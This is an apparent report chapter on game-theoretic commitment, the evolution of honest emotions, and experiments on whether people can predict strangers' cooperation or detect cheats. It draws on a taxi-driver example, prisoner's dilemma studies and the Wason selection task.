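A deposit protects the driver even if she doesn't know about it, but she will stop for a robber only if she believes he has left one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance that the second player misreads the first player's move can eliminate the advantage the first player gains by committing himself.

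To see why, suppose for simplicity that the driver knows the man at the kerb is a robber, and that her phone shows whether he has left a deposit and is right 99 percent of the time. If she were certain that he had left one, she would treat a "no deposit" message as an error and stop anyway. But then he would have no reason to leave a deposit, since without it he could rob her and get 4. So she cannot be certain that he will leave one. If both players must settle on one definite plan, the only stable outcome is that he leaves nothing and she never stops.

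Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomize their choices. If mixed strategies are allowed and the error is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to full commitment. In the taxi example, the robber leaves a deposit 99 percent of the time. The driver always stops after a "deposit" message and stops about 24 percent of the time after a "no deposit" message. A "no deposit" message is then as likely to be wrong as right, so she neither gains nor loses on average by stopping. The robber averages about 0.99 whether he leaves a deposit or not, almost as much as the 1 he would get if she saw perfectly.

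This outcome is possible as long as the message is right at least 80 percent of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated a threshold of 75 percent for Bagwell's own example. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that small errors also usually leave at least one of the original commitment outcomes nearly intact in games with more players.

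It is hard to believe that a robber would randomise so exactly, and a simpler reply does not require it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, point out that Bagwell's argument holds only if the second player is certain what the first will do. Suppose that 5 of every 100 robbers never leave a deposit. If the other 95 all leave one, the driver will see a "no deposit" message from about six robbers in every 100, and five of those messages will be correct. She should therefore drive on when she sees that message, which gives the other 95 a reason to leave deposits.

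The experimental evidence also favours the critics. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's with signals of different quality, and the behaviour of experienced players did not support his prediction.

Checking can also take effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, commitment loses its value if the second player must make even a small effort to observe it. A driver who is sure that everyone has left a deposit won't check, so robbers can stop leaving deposits. Commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational.

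### Guilt and anger

Guilt can bind someone much as a deposit does. If a man's guilt over robbing the driver would outweigh his extra gain of 3, he would rather pay her. Unlike a deposit, his guilt is not something she can steal or he can take back by force. But if she cannot see that he would feel guilty, she will still refuse to drive him, and he will have to walk home.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises. Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. A blush may embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage when he needs others' trust. Frank developed the theory in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins's *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012) explains that guilt can stop people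 from cheating when calm calculation favours it, while anger can drive them to punish a cheat when punishment is not worth the trouble.

Anger therefore makes the threat to the hostage princess more credible. A holder who would gain nothing by harming her may still do so in a rage, and a king who knows this has more reason to keep his word. Similarly, a taxi driver known for chasing robbers at any risk to herself may seldom have to do it. But if a robber doesn't know her reputation, her temper only puts her in more danger.

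Raub notes that the theory of hostages leads to the same conclusion about preferences. If self-interested people could change what they want, they would do so before a trust game, because others can trust a trustee who no longer wants to cheat. Few people can change their feelings at will, but parents can try to raise children who feel guilty when they cheat.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* remarks that Frank's idea has played a surprisingly small role in the scientific debate. Part of the reason may be that most models of the evolution of cooperation start from prisoner's dilemmas or similar games. In a trust game, a trustee gains as soon as the truster sees that he is committed, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner who sees that someone is bound to cooperate will exploit him. Commitment helps there only if it makes the partner cooperate too, or if committed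 people can find each other.

### Why cooperators and defectors coexist

Frank's model concerns the second possibility. Two cooperators who work together get 4 each, and two defectors get 2 each. If a cooperator works with a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 6. Cooperators have feelings that keep them honest, and these feelings show.

If anyone could see these feelings at a glance, cooperators would deal only with one another and get 4, leaving defectors to deal with one another and get 2. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, from Living Economics, points out that defectors would then die out, so their survival suggests that they do prey on cooperators. If nobody could see the feelings at all, defectors would always do better. If a fraction *x* of the population were cooperators, a cooperator would average 4*x* and a defector 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*), which is always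 2 more.

Frank's assumption lies between these extremes. A cooperator can identify another cooperator, but only by giving up 1 in time and effort to inspect potential partners. If she inspects, she gets 4 − 1 = 3. If she takes whoever comes along, she averages 4*x*. Inspection is worthwhile only when:

4*x* < 3, or *x* < 75%

When cooperators make up less than 75 percent of the population, they inspect and get 3, while defectors can pair only with each other and get 2, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 75 percent, cooperators stop inspecting. Defectors can then exploit them and average at least 5, so the share of defectors grows. The population is stable at around three quarters cooperators. Cooperators average 3 there, compared with the 4 they would get if there were no defectors.

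Easier inspection reduces the number of defectors without eliminating them. If inspecting reduced a cooperator's payoff by only 0.4, she would stop inspecting when cooperators exceeded 90 percent of the population. Taxi drivers could similarly look less carefully at the people who hail them as a city becomes safer, which would make robbery easier. If inspecting reduced a cooperator's payoff by more than 2, she would end up with less than defectors get from one another, and cooperation would die out.

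The model makes it rather easy for cooperation to begin, because a cooperator gives up the same 1 unit to find a partner whether cooperators are common or rare. Suppose she instead gives up 0.4 for each person she inspects. If one person in ten is a cooperator, she inspects ten people on average and gives up 4, which is everything she could gain. Cooperators who inspect then do better than defectors only when cooperators already make up more than 20 percent of the population. Above about 89 percent they stop inspecting, so the stable mixture remains, but a population with only a few cooperators can no longer reach it on its own.

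Harris's *Preferences and Cooperation* reaches a similar result with a model in which individuals can give up some of their payoff to learn a partner's preferences. A preference for returning like for like cannot spread from a small share of the population if cooperation brings only a modest advantage or if the preference is intense. This holds however little individuals give up for the information, unless it is free.

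### Gauthier's partly transparent people

Frank explained how honest feelings could survive, while Gauthier asked whether a rational person has reason to become honest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He compared a conditional cooperator, who cooperates only with people he believes share his disposition, with an opportunist, who cheats whenever it pays.

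The payoffs from Frank's model show how the argument works. Let *x* now be the share of conditional cooperators. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with chance *m*. When one meets an opportunist, he mistakes him for a cooperator and is cheated with chance *e*. In every other meeting both defect and get 2. The average payoffs are then:

- conditional cooperator: 2 + 2*xm* − 2(1 − *x*)*e*
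- opportunist: 2 + 4*xe*

The conditional cooperator does better when:

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*x*

| Share of conditional cooperators | How many times *m* must exceed *e* |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

If half the population are conditional cooperators and they recognise one another 60 percent of the time, they do better than opportunists as long as opportunists fool them less than 20 percent of the time. If only one person in ten is a conditional cooperator, that limit falls to about 5 percent. Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest where honesty is already common, which fits Faulkner's complaint that fair-minded people need either large numbers or good recognition.

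The advantage comes entirely from how other people see him. A rational person who understood this would have reason to become honest, but even more reason to seem honest while remaining an opportunist. Gauthier has to assume that faking honesty is much harder than becoming honest. Frank makes the same assumption about emotions.

### Could a cheat fake the feeling?

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, state the main objection to what they call the Frank-Hirshleifer model. If honest displays such as blushing are merely harder for defectors to produce, natural selection will favour any mutation that lets a defector produce them as easily as a cooperator does, which is the same problem that falsebeards pose.

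In Frank's model, the pressure to mimic would be strong. Suppose a fraction *f* of those who pass inspection are mimics. A cooperator who inspects averages 4(1 − *f*) − 1, or 3 − 4*f*. A mimic who doesn't inspect averages 6(1 − *f*) + 2*f*, or 6 − 4*f*. The mimic's average is 3 higher whatever the value of *f*, so he does better than a cooperator unless producing the display lowers his payoff by 3 or more. Once mimics exceed a quarter of those who pass, cooperators do worse than open defectors who deal only with one another.

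Frank replies that emotional displays did not begin as signals. Blushing and many facial movements accompany the feeling, and most people cannot produce them at will. A mimic would have to produce the outward signs without the feeling that normally causes them, and deceive observers who have much to gain by noticing any difference. Frank also accepts that some mimicry succeeds. His theory requires displays to be informative but not perfect, and it predicts some defectors in any population.

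This is a good answer to the worry that a person could learn to fake guilt, but a weaker one to the objection about mutants, whose displays no longer depend on what they feel. The theory does not guarantee that the link between feeling and display will last, and Manson and colleagues cite a model in which guilt and accurate prediction together fail to keep unconditional defectors out.

Observers can evolve too. Manson and colleagues add that a continuing arms race between deceptive signallers and sceptical observers could produce frequent cooperation and rare exploitation. That mixture would closely resemble Frank's, but it would depend on observers continually improving. Heller and Mohlin's model of deception likewise supports cooperation only when deceiving takes enough effort. The models cannot show how much effort it takes to fake an emotion, because that depends on human faces and minds.

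Even a blush that nobody could fake would be of limited use to the driver. It exposes a liar with a conscience, whom guilt might still restrain, but a liar who feels nothing stays as pale as an honest man. The absence of a blush reassures people who know that the man blushes when he lies. His friends may know this, but the driver has never seen him before.

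## Can people read a stranger's intentions from face and speech?

A stranger's face, voice or posture might reveal his intentions even to someone who doesn't know how he normally behaves. Psychologists and economists have tested this by having strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once, for money, and asking other people to guess who cooperated. The judges have based their guesses on anything from half an hour of conversation to a single photograph.

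A judge can guess correctly most of the time without being able to tell cooperators from defectors. If 70 of every 100 players cooperate, a judge who calls everyone a cooperator is right 70 percent of the time, and one who calls a random 60 percent of players cooperators is right 54 percent of the time. Researchers therefore compare judges' scores with the scores expected from giving the same number of "cooperator" verdicts at random.

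### Talking before an announced game

In 1993 Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested Frank's theory of honest emotions. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other player got nothing. The students predicted one another's choices better than chance.

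*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), a companion paper about games with the same payoffs, describes what the players said to each other. Players chose in private, and the researchers added a random sum to each payment so that nobody could work out what a partner had done. When players could make promises, 29 percent of economics students and 26 percent of other students defected. When the rules forbade promises, the rates were 72 and 47 percent. In the conversations the researchers recorded, every player promised every partner to cooperate, so a promise didn't help predict who would cooperate.

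Brosig (2002) and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) also reported that people who had talked in pairs for ten minutes predicted their partners' choices better than chance. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three more experiments and combined the results of all six. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that the judge predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the judge cannot tell cooperators from defectors.

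| Experiment | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | Groups of three or four, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | Groups of three, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | Pairs or groups of three, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
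| All six combined | 702 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

If a judge is right equally often about cooperators and defectors, with accuracy *a*, the odds ratio is [*a*/(1 − *a*)]². The combined odds ratio of 2.19 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 60 percent, with an interval from 54 to 65 percent. Sparks and colleagues conclude that people can figuratively "see inside" the minds of others, which overstates what an accuracy of about 60 percent shows.

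Results also varied across the six experiments more than chance would explain. Judges did best in the third new experiment, where players knew that their partners would learn what they had chosen. Without that experiment, the combined ratio falls to 1.99, or about 59 percent. Some players already knew each other, but excluding them where the records allowed made little difference. The researchers also excluded anyone who openly said he would defect, because his partners always believed him.

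### Small talk before a surprise game

Manson and colleagues invited 105 students to a study of small talk among strangers and had them chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. The students learned only afterward that they would play a game. For each of the other two people in the group, each student could keep $3 or give it to that person, in which case the researchers would double it.

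The students gave the money away 66 percent of the time. They then earned $1 for each correct guess about what the others had done to them and to each other. Two other groups watched a video of one or more of the conversations and guessed about the same decisions. Only one group knew about the game before watching.

| Who guessed | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Students, about choices that affected them | 53% | 52% |
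| Students, about the other two's choices towards each other | 54% | 57% |
| Viewers who did not know about the game | 56% | 51% |
| Viewers who knew about the game | 52% | 50% |

Only the viewers who did not know about the game came close to beating chance. Their edge came entirely from 29 people judging the opposite sex. The researchers had not predicted this and doubt the obvious evolutionary explanation, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. All four sets of viewers would have scored higher, at about 66 percent, by saying that everyone cooperated.

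The students also agreed with one another no more often than chance. If they had all reacted the same way to a shifty or warm manner, they would have agreed more often, even when they were wrong. They seem to have relied on their own behaviour instead, since 87 percent of their guesses about a partner matched what they had just done to that partner. Some who had kept the money may have expected the same of their partners to feel less like cheats.

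Students' choices followed patterns that their partners might have detected. More than 90 percent of students treated both partners alike, and those who grew up in wealthier areas cooperated more. Students who scored high on callousness and manipulation tended to defect against partners who had interrupted them a lot or with whom they had found nothing in common. Yet once the researchers controlled for the partners' own choices, partners expected these students to be more cooperative than others. Manson and colleagues think the partners could see the relevant clues but had the wrong idea of what a defector is like.

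### What the announcement changes

Sparks and colleagues object that a surprise game gives defectors no reason to disguise themselves, so it leaves out the deceit that makes the problem interesting. The lack of disguise should make the judges' task easier, but the surprise also removes most of what they could detect. A student chatting about his courses has no plan to keep $3, because he doesn't know that anyone will offer him the choice. His partners can look only for a disposition that might or might not lead him to defect.

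When players know about the game, some decide to defect while they are still talking. If such a player then promises to cooperate, he is lying about his intentions, and his partners can look for signs of the lie in his voice, face or wording. Manson and colleagues point out that the partners' task is then to detect liars rather than defectors.

Both sets of results may therefore be right. People may be slightly able to tell when someone is lying about a game, but unable to tell from ordinary conversation how that person would play one. The experiments don't establish this, because they also differ in how long people talked, and in some of them it is unclear whether players guessed before or after choosing. The clearest test would be to recruit one group of students and tell half of them about the game in advance.

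Some evidence also suggests that people can predict others' choices in surprise games. Kikuchi and colleagues found in 1997 that only people who were generally trusting could do it. DeSteno and colleagues found in 2012 that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices more accurately than strangers who had used a web chat.

The driver's situation is closer to an announced game, because a robber already knows what he means to do when he raises his hand. But she has only a few seconds to study him, whereas the players had at least ten minutes to study each other.

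### Crossed arms and smiles

DeSteno and colleagues also looked for gestures that predicted defection. After each conversation, players chose how many tokens to give their partner. Those who had more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces gave fewer. The researchers then had people talk to a humanlike robot, and people expected it to be less generous when it made these four gestures than when it made others.

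The robot is a clever control because an operator can change its gestures and leave everything else about it the same, and it shows that the gestures influence what people expect. People are right to be influenced only if the gestures also predict how human players behave, and Manson and colleagues did not find that they do. They obtained the original instructions for counting the gestures and applied them to 90 of their students. Those who defected against both partners averaged 5.1 on the combined measure, compared with 4.7 for those who cooperated with both, a difference well within chance. The gestures did not affect what the guessers expected either.

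Manson and colleagues did not repeat the earlier study exactly, because their students talked in groups of three and had to give everything or nothing. The gestures might still mean something when two people talk alone. But a driver cannot use a clue that disappears when a third person joins the conversation, and a man at the kerb may fold his arms because he is cold.

Smiles were a somewhat better guide to cooperation. Reed and colleagues found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than people who showed contempt. Psychologists distinguish ordinary smiles from Duchenne smiles, which also tighten the muscles around the eyes and are supposedly harder to produce at will. According to the theory of honest emotions, only Duchenne smiles should be a reliable sign of cooperation, but both kinds were associated with it. The smiles may have been informative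 only because the players did not expect anyone to examine their faces.

### Photographs and silent clips

A photograph has no speech or movement, so it shows a judge little more than the structure of a face. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) recruited 300 people in Spain and had them play a prisoner's dilemma so that they understood it. Each person then saw 20 photographs of people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment, and judged whether they had cooperated. The faces in the photographs looked into the camera with a neutral expression. The judges knew that half of the people photographed had cooperated, and they earned 20 pence for each correct answer.

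The judges were right 50.8 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. The upper end of the 95 percent interval was 52 percent, so even a modest skill is unlikely to have gone undetected. Judges correctly identified more of the cooperators (53.7 percent) than of the defectors (47.9 percent), mainly because they called slightly more than half of everyone a cooperator. Asking them to answer within five seconds rather than wait made no clear difference overall, although those who answered quickly judged 54 percent of the men correctly.

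Lohse and colleagues also found that judges were better at recognising people who had made the same choice as they had. Judges could do this without reading faces, by assuming that others resemble them. A cooperator who assumes this will guess "cooperator" more often, and so will be right about more of the cooperators and fewer of the defectors.

A neutral portrait may leave out expressions that matter. In 2007 Verplaetse and colleagues photographed students at the moment they chose whether to cooperate or defect, and reported that other people could tell who was defecting. But when Sylwester, Lyons and colleagues showed 26 of these photographs to 99 students in Newcastle, the students averaged 13 correct answers, no better than guessing (*The role of Theory of Mind in assessing cooperative intentions*, 2012).

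Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, added video clips and also measured how well judges guessed without seeing anyone. They filmed 94 American students in the seconds before each chose whether to split $10 with a partner or try to take it all. Then 422 people from around the world guessed what each student had done. Some saw a silent clip of two or three seconds, some saw a still from it, some were told only whether the student was male or female, and some saw only an identification number.

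In the first round, 74.5 percent of the students chose to split, including 86 percent of the women and 61 percent of the men. Judges who knew a student's sex did better than chance at identifying who split, but those who saw a photograph or a clip did no better than those who saw only the word "male" or "female". The faces apparently helped only because they showed the student's sex. The judges expected 64 percent of women and 44 percent of men to split, so they were right that women split more often but underestimated both rates.

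Knowing that women split more often on average raises the estimate for every woman by the same amount, so it cannot separate an honest woman from a dishonest one. It also should not have changed anyone's guess, because most men split too. A judge who wanted as many correct answers as possible would have said "split" all 94 times and been right 74.5 percent of the time. The judges identified 59.8 percent of those who split and 44.8 percent of those who did not, so they were right about 56 percent of the time.

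An average can still matter to someone who needs more than an even chance of cooperation. Someone who required a chance above 75 percent should have accepted these women and refused these men. The taxi drivers who preferred female passengers reasoned this way, and the result is just as hard on honest men, since 61 of every 100 refused would have split the money. The figures also describe students at one American university playing one game, and a driver has no reason to think they apply where she works.

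The judges guessed much more accurately once they had seen how both players in each pair chose in the first round. Their accuracy in predicting second-round choices rose in every group, including the one that had only identification numbers. Judges who could see faces now did slightly better than those who could not. Schniter and Shields are unsure why, though a face may be more informative when the viewer knows that the person has just been cheated.

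People act on faces even though faces reveal little. For *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues made two versions of each of 20 computer-generated faces, one that people tend to find trustworthy and one they do not. Fifteen participants, who believed the faces stood for real players, invested 42 percent more in the trustworthy-looking versions. In another experiment, participants also saw how each player had behaved in the past. They invested 67 of their 100 virtual pounds in players with a good record and 21 in players with a bad one, but they still invested 6 percent more in the trustworthy-looking versions.

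A feature that robbers cannot fake, such as the shape of the skull, helps the driver only if robbers have it less often than honest people do. Rezlescu and colleagues do not claim that the faces people trust belong to more trustworthy people, and the results with real photographs give little reason to think they do.

### Watching people lie for money

A judge has a better chance of reading intentions from the *Golden Balls* finals than from a photograph, because the contestants were playing for large sums and many were lying. Sylwester and colleagues showed 88 people clips of 40 finalists, 21 of whom chose to split the jackpot. Half the viewers watched the finalists trying to persuade each other for a minute or two. The other half saw only the last few seconds, after the talking had stopped and just before the finalists revealed their choices.

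Viewers of the short clips were right 52.6 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, while viewers of the long clips were right 49.5 percent of the time. The extra talk helped the liars, as viewers identified 54 percent of the stealers from the short clips but only 41 percent from the long ones. In the long clips, they judged about 59 percent of the stealers and 57 percent of the genuine splitters to be splitters, so the dishonest contestants were at least as convincing as the honest ones.

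The viewers also took a mindreading test, in which they matched photographs of eyes with words for emotions. Among those who watched the long clips, people with higher scores recognised more of the splitters but fewer of the stealers. They may have been more sensitive to whatever a contestant was trying to convey, which would help them recognise honest contestants but also make them easier to deceive.

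The conversations did contain useful evidence, because contestants who explicitly promised to split were more likely to do so. On van den Assem and colleagues' figures from their larger set of finals, predicting "split" for everyone who made that promise and "steal" for everyone else would be right roughly 65 percent of the time. The viewers probably focused on how sincere contestants seemed and missed what they had said.

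Research on lying in general has found similar results. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put people's average accuracy at telling lies from truths at 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. Some researchers believe that a few individuals are far better than this, but some people will score well by chance. If 1,000 people each judge 20 statements by tossing a coin, about 21 of them will get at least 15 right. To show real skill, a high scorer has to do well again with new liars.

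### What a small edge is worth

Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who hail the driver are honest and the other 20 are robbers, and that she judges 54 percent of each group correctly.

| Her verdict | Honest people | Robbers | Share who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 43.2 | 9.2 | 82% |
| Dishonest | 36.8 | 10.8 | 77% |

She needs only an even chance that a person is honest to make stopping worthwhile, so she should stop even for the people she thinks are dishonest. She makes 180 from every 100 people if she stops for everyone, but only 102 if she refuses the ones she thinks are dishonest. Although her judgement is slightly better than chance, acting on it reduces her earnings by more than two fifths.

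A verdict should change her decision only when she would otherwise be close to indifferent. With the usual payoffs and 54 percent accuracy, this happens when between 46 and 54 percent of people are honest. Outside that range she should ignore the verdict, refusing everyone below it and accepting everyone above it. If she fears murder and needs a 99 percent chance that a stranger is honest, the range is only about 98.8 to 99.1 percent.

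Even in the middle of the range, the gain is small. If exactly half of the people are honest, she makes 0 whether she carries everyone or no one. If she carries only those she judges honest, with 54 percent accuracy, she makes 12 per 100 people. She would make 30 at 60 percent accuracy and 150 if she could identify every robber. Over 7,000 strangers a year, 54 percent accuracy would bring her 840, as much as 280 honest fares, but only if she works where honest people and robbers are almost equally common.

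Impressions are more useful in combination with other evidence. A favourable verdict multiplies the odds that someone is honest by *a*/(1 − *a*), or 1.17 when accuracy *a* is 54 percent. In the earlier taxi-driver example, a single sign doubled the odds. A driver would need more than four independent favourable impressions to match that. Impressions that several people form from the same smile are not independent.

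### Is it enough to keep cheats out?

In the evolutionary model from earlier in the report, established cooperators needed 60 percent accuracy to resist defectors when a favour cost 1 and brought 3. That is almost exactly the accuracy implied by the announced games. To compare the other experiments, we need to allow for judges who are right more often about one type than the other. Suppose cooperators help a fraction *H* of the cooperators they meet and a fraction *F* of the defectors. Cooperators then average *H*(*b* − *c*), while a rare defector averages *Fb*. Cooperators do better when:

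*b*/*c* > *H* / (*H* − *F*)

The table applies this condition to the measured rates, as if the judges had helped everyone they took for a cooperator.

| Evidence the judges had | Cooperators accepted | Defectors accepted | How many times its cost a favour must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk before an announced game | 60% | 40% | 3.1 |
| Lies and truths in general | 54% | 46% | 6.8 |
| *Golden Balls*, last few seconds | 51% | 46% | 10 |
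| Schniter and Shields's students, first round | 60% | 55% | 13 |
| Neutral photographs | 54% | 52% | 34 |
| *Golden Balls*, full conversation | 57% | 59% | No value is enough |

The first two rows assume equal accuracy about both types. The lower rows rest on differences of a few percentage points, and the one for photographs could easily be due to chance, so the exact values are unreliable, but the general pattern is clearer. With a real conversation about a known game, people are just about accurate enough to protect cooperation when a favour gives the recipient three times what the giver loses. From a brief look, they could protect it only when the recipient gains vastly more than the giver loses.

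Leniency makes the problem worse. The judges studied by Sparks and colleagues predicted cooperation too often. If judges with the combined odds ratio of 2.19 accept 80 percent of cooperators, they also accept about 65 percent of defectors. If a favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, cooperators average 1.6 and a defector averages 1.94, so defectors spread. If the same judges are strict and accept only 40 percent of cooperators, they accept about 23 percent of defectors. Cooperators then average 0.8 and a defector averages 0.7, so cooperation survives, though everyone is half as well off. Neither policy would help a few cooperators spread among defectors.

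These results support Barrett and colleagues' premise that intentions are hard to detect, even for humans, who ought to be better at it than any other species. They fit less well with the suggestion that human mindreading and cooperation evolved together, since one might expect that history to have given people more than a slight edge. The usual reply is that deception evolved too. Myagkov and Orbell note that in an arms race between mindreading and manipulation, both abilities could keep improving without either gaining on the other. Sylwester and colleagues explain their own results the same way.

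An accuracy near 50 percent could therefore mean that people are expert at both detecting and deceiving, or poor at both. Experiments that draw judges and players from the same population cannot easily distinguish these explanations. One way to distinguish them is to test judges on people who have nothing to hide. Manson and colleagues did this, and their judges still performed at chance. But those players had not yet formed an intention to read, so even an expert detector might have failed.

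The players also cooperated far more than their ability to read each other would justify. Two thirds of Manson and colleagues' students gave their money away, and three quarters of Schniter and Shields's students chose to split in the first round, but after a brief look or ten minutes of talk, other people could hardly tell which students would cooperate. The students must therefore have cooperated for some reason other than being able to see who deserved it.

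## Working out motives from what others stand to gain

Even if a stranger's face reveals almost nothing, the driver can consider his situation. She carries more cash at the end of a shift than at the start, so a robber has more to gain from her then. If a passenger has just seen her open a full cash box, she should watch him more closely, however pleasant he seems. This is also mindreading, because she infers what he is likely to do from what he wants and knows. But an honest passenger and a robber can both see the cash box. They differ in how much guilt or fear they would feel about robbing her, which she cannot observe, so knowing what a robber could gain helps her judge when to be on guard but gives her little help in working out whom to suspect.

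### A problem with four cards

Barrett and colleagues' claim about mindreading and cooperation draws on an experiment in which people looked for cheats after reading about others' motives. It used the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) asked students to imagine supervising four volunteers who assign children to high schools. Grover High is excellent because people in Grover City pay high taxes to support it. Hanover High is poor because people in Hanover, who are just as well off, refuse to pay. The rule is that if a child goes to Grover High, the child must live in Grover City.

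Each of four cards represents one child, with the child's school on one side and town on the other. The student sees one side of each card and must say which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone broke the rule.

| Visible side | Could the hidden side show a breach? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Grover High | Yes, if the child lives outside Grover City | Yes |
| Grover City | No, because a child from Grover City may go to either school | No |
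| Hanover High | No, because the rule does not restrict entry to Hanover High | No |
| Town of Hanover | Yes, if the child goes to Grover High | Yes |

People do badly at this puzzle when the rule only describes something, such as that biologists enjoy camping. Only 5 to 30 percent choose exactly the right two cards. About half forget to check the person who does not enjoy camping, who might be a biologist. But when the rule sets a condition for getting a benefit and breaking it would be cheating, 65 to 80 percent get it right, even when the rule is strange, such as one that offers cassava root in return for a facial tattoo. Cosmides and colleagues report the same pattern among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

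Cosmides and Tooby explain this with a set of mental procedures that evolved for handling exchanges, including one for detecting cheats. In their account, only deliberate breaches count as cheating, so they expect people to look harder for these than for mistakes. If people had simply learned to protect what they are owed, they should be equally good at finding both, since a mistake causes the same loss.

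### Motive, opportunity and intent

To test this, Cosmides and colleagues gave each of 350 students in California one of eight versions of the school problem. The rule and the cards stayed the same, but the story varied in three ways. The volunteers either had teenage children to place, which gave them a motive to cheat, or had no children in school. They could see either whose documents they were handling or only code numbers, which removed the opportunity to cheat. The supervisor had either overheard that some of them intended to break the rule or suspected only innocent mistakes.

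| What the story included | Students who chose the right two cards |
|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and intent | 64% |
| Motive and intent | 46% |
| Intent and opportunity | 44% |
| Motive and opportunity | 41% |
| Intent only | 28% |
| Motive only | 26% |
| Opportunity only | 23% |
| None of them | 26% |

Cosmides and colleagues describe this as a drop of about 20 percentage points each time they removed a factor. That is true going from three factors to two and from two to one, but removing the last factor made no difference. Averaged over all eight versions, intent raised the success rate by 17 points, motive by 14 and opportunity by 11. Perhaps about a quarter of students can solve the puzzle by logic whatever the story, and the others need at least two reasons to suspect a cheat before they look in the right places.

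An earlier version of the problem gave similar results. When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 68 percent of students chose correctly. The share fell to 45 percent when the volunteers were angry with the supervisor and might have broken the rule to embarrass her, and to 27 percent when they were kind but absent-minded old ladies.

These experiments show that people search more effectively for rule-breakers when they have reason to expect deliberate cheats, but not that people can identify a cheat. The students never turned the cards over, and the story told them whether the volunteers meant to break the rule. The driver isn't told whether a stranger plans to rob her, and even if she knew exactly what to check, she would have nothing like the back of a card to reliably show his intentions.

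### Is it the logic of obligation?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, argued that the puzzle's results have nothing to do with cheats. The camping rule describes what is the case, whereas the school rule states what people must do, and he thought these two kinds of rule have different logical structures. On Fodor's analysis, a rule that people under 18 must drink Coke simply requires Coke of them, so it is easy to see that someone with a different drink needs checking. If he is right, people should do well with any rule that imposes an obligation.

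In *When Falsification Strikes*, their reply to Fodor, Cosmides and Tooby use experiments that Philip Beaman published in 2002. Beaman tested a rule about letters and numbers on cards and a rule about under-18s drinking Coke, each with and without a statement that the rule was a requirement. Adding the statement raised the share of people who checked the crucial card from 25 to 40 percent for the letters rule and from 65 to 90 percent for the drinking rule. Obligation helped, as Fodor said, but changing the subject from letters to drinks helped much more.

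Cosmides and Tooby also kept the requirement about Coke and changed what one of the people was drinking. Sixty-four percent of students solved the problem when the drink was beer, compared with 44 percent when it was milk, which breaks the rule just as clearly but isn't a forbidden pleasure for a teenager. The groups had only 33 and 32 students, so the difference could be due to chance.

The school rule is better evidence. Cosmides and colleagues gave 29 students a version in which the rule served only to help the Board of Education plan how many teachers each school needed. It didn't mention taxes or school quality. The rule was still an obligation and its wording was unchanged, but only three students solved the problem, which is very hard to explain if obligation is what matters.

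People are also good at spotting violations of safety rules, such as the rule to wear a gas mask when working with toxic gas, although nobody who breaks such a rule is cheating. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a separate mental system for avoiding hazards. They point out that people look for accidental breaches of safety rules as readily as deliberate ones, since both are equally dangerous. They also note that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while leaving reasoning about hazards intact.

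### Is it just reading comprehension?

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, make a more general objection. People have to understand the text before they can reason about the cards, and in understanding it they form an impression of which facts matter. Sperber and Girotto think that most people choose the cards that seem relevant without reasoning further, so the puzzle shows how they understand stories and very little about how they reason. Earlier work with colleagues supports this. Changing what seemed relevant led more than half of participants to solve a purely descriptive problem, and in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) it led more than 80 percent to fail a problem about an obligation.

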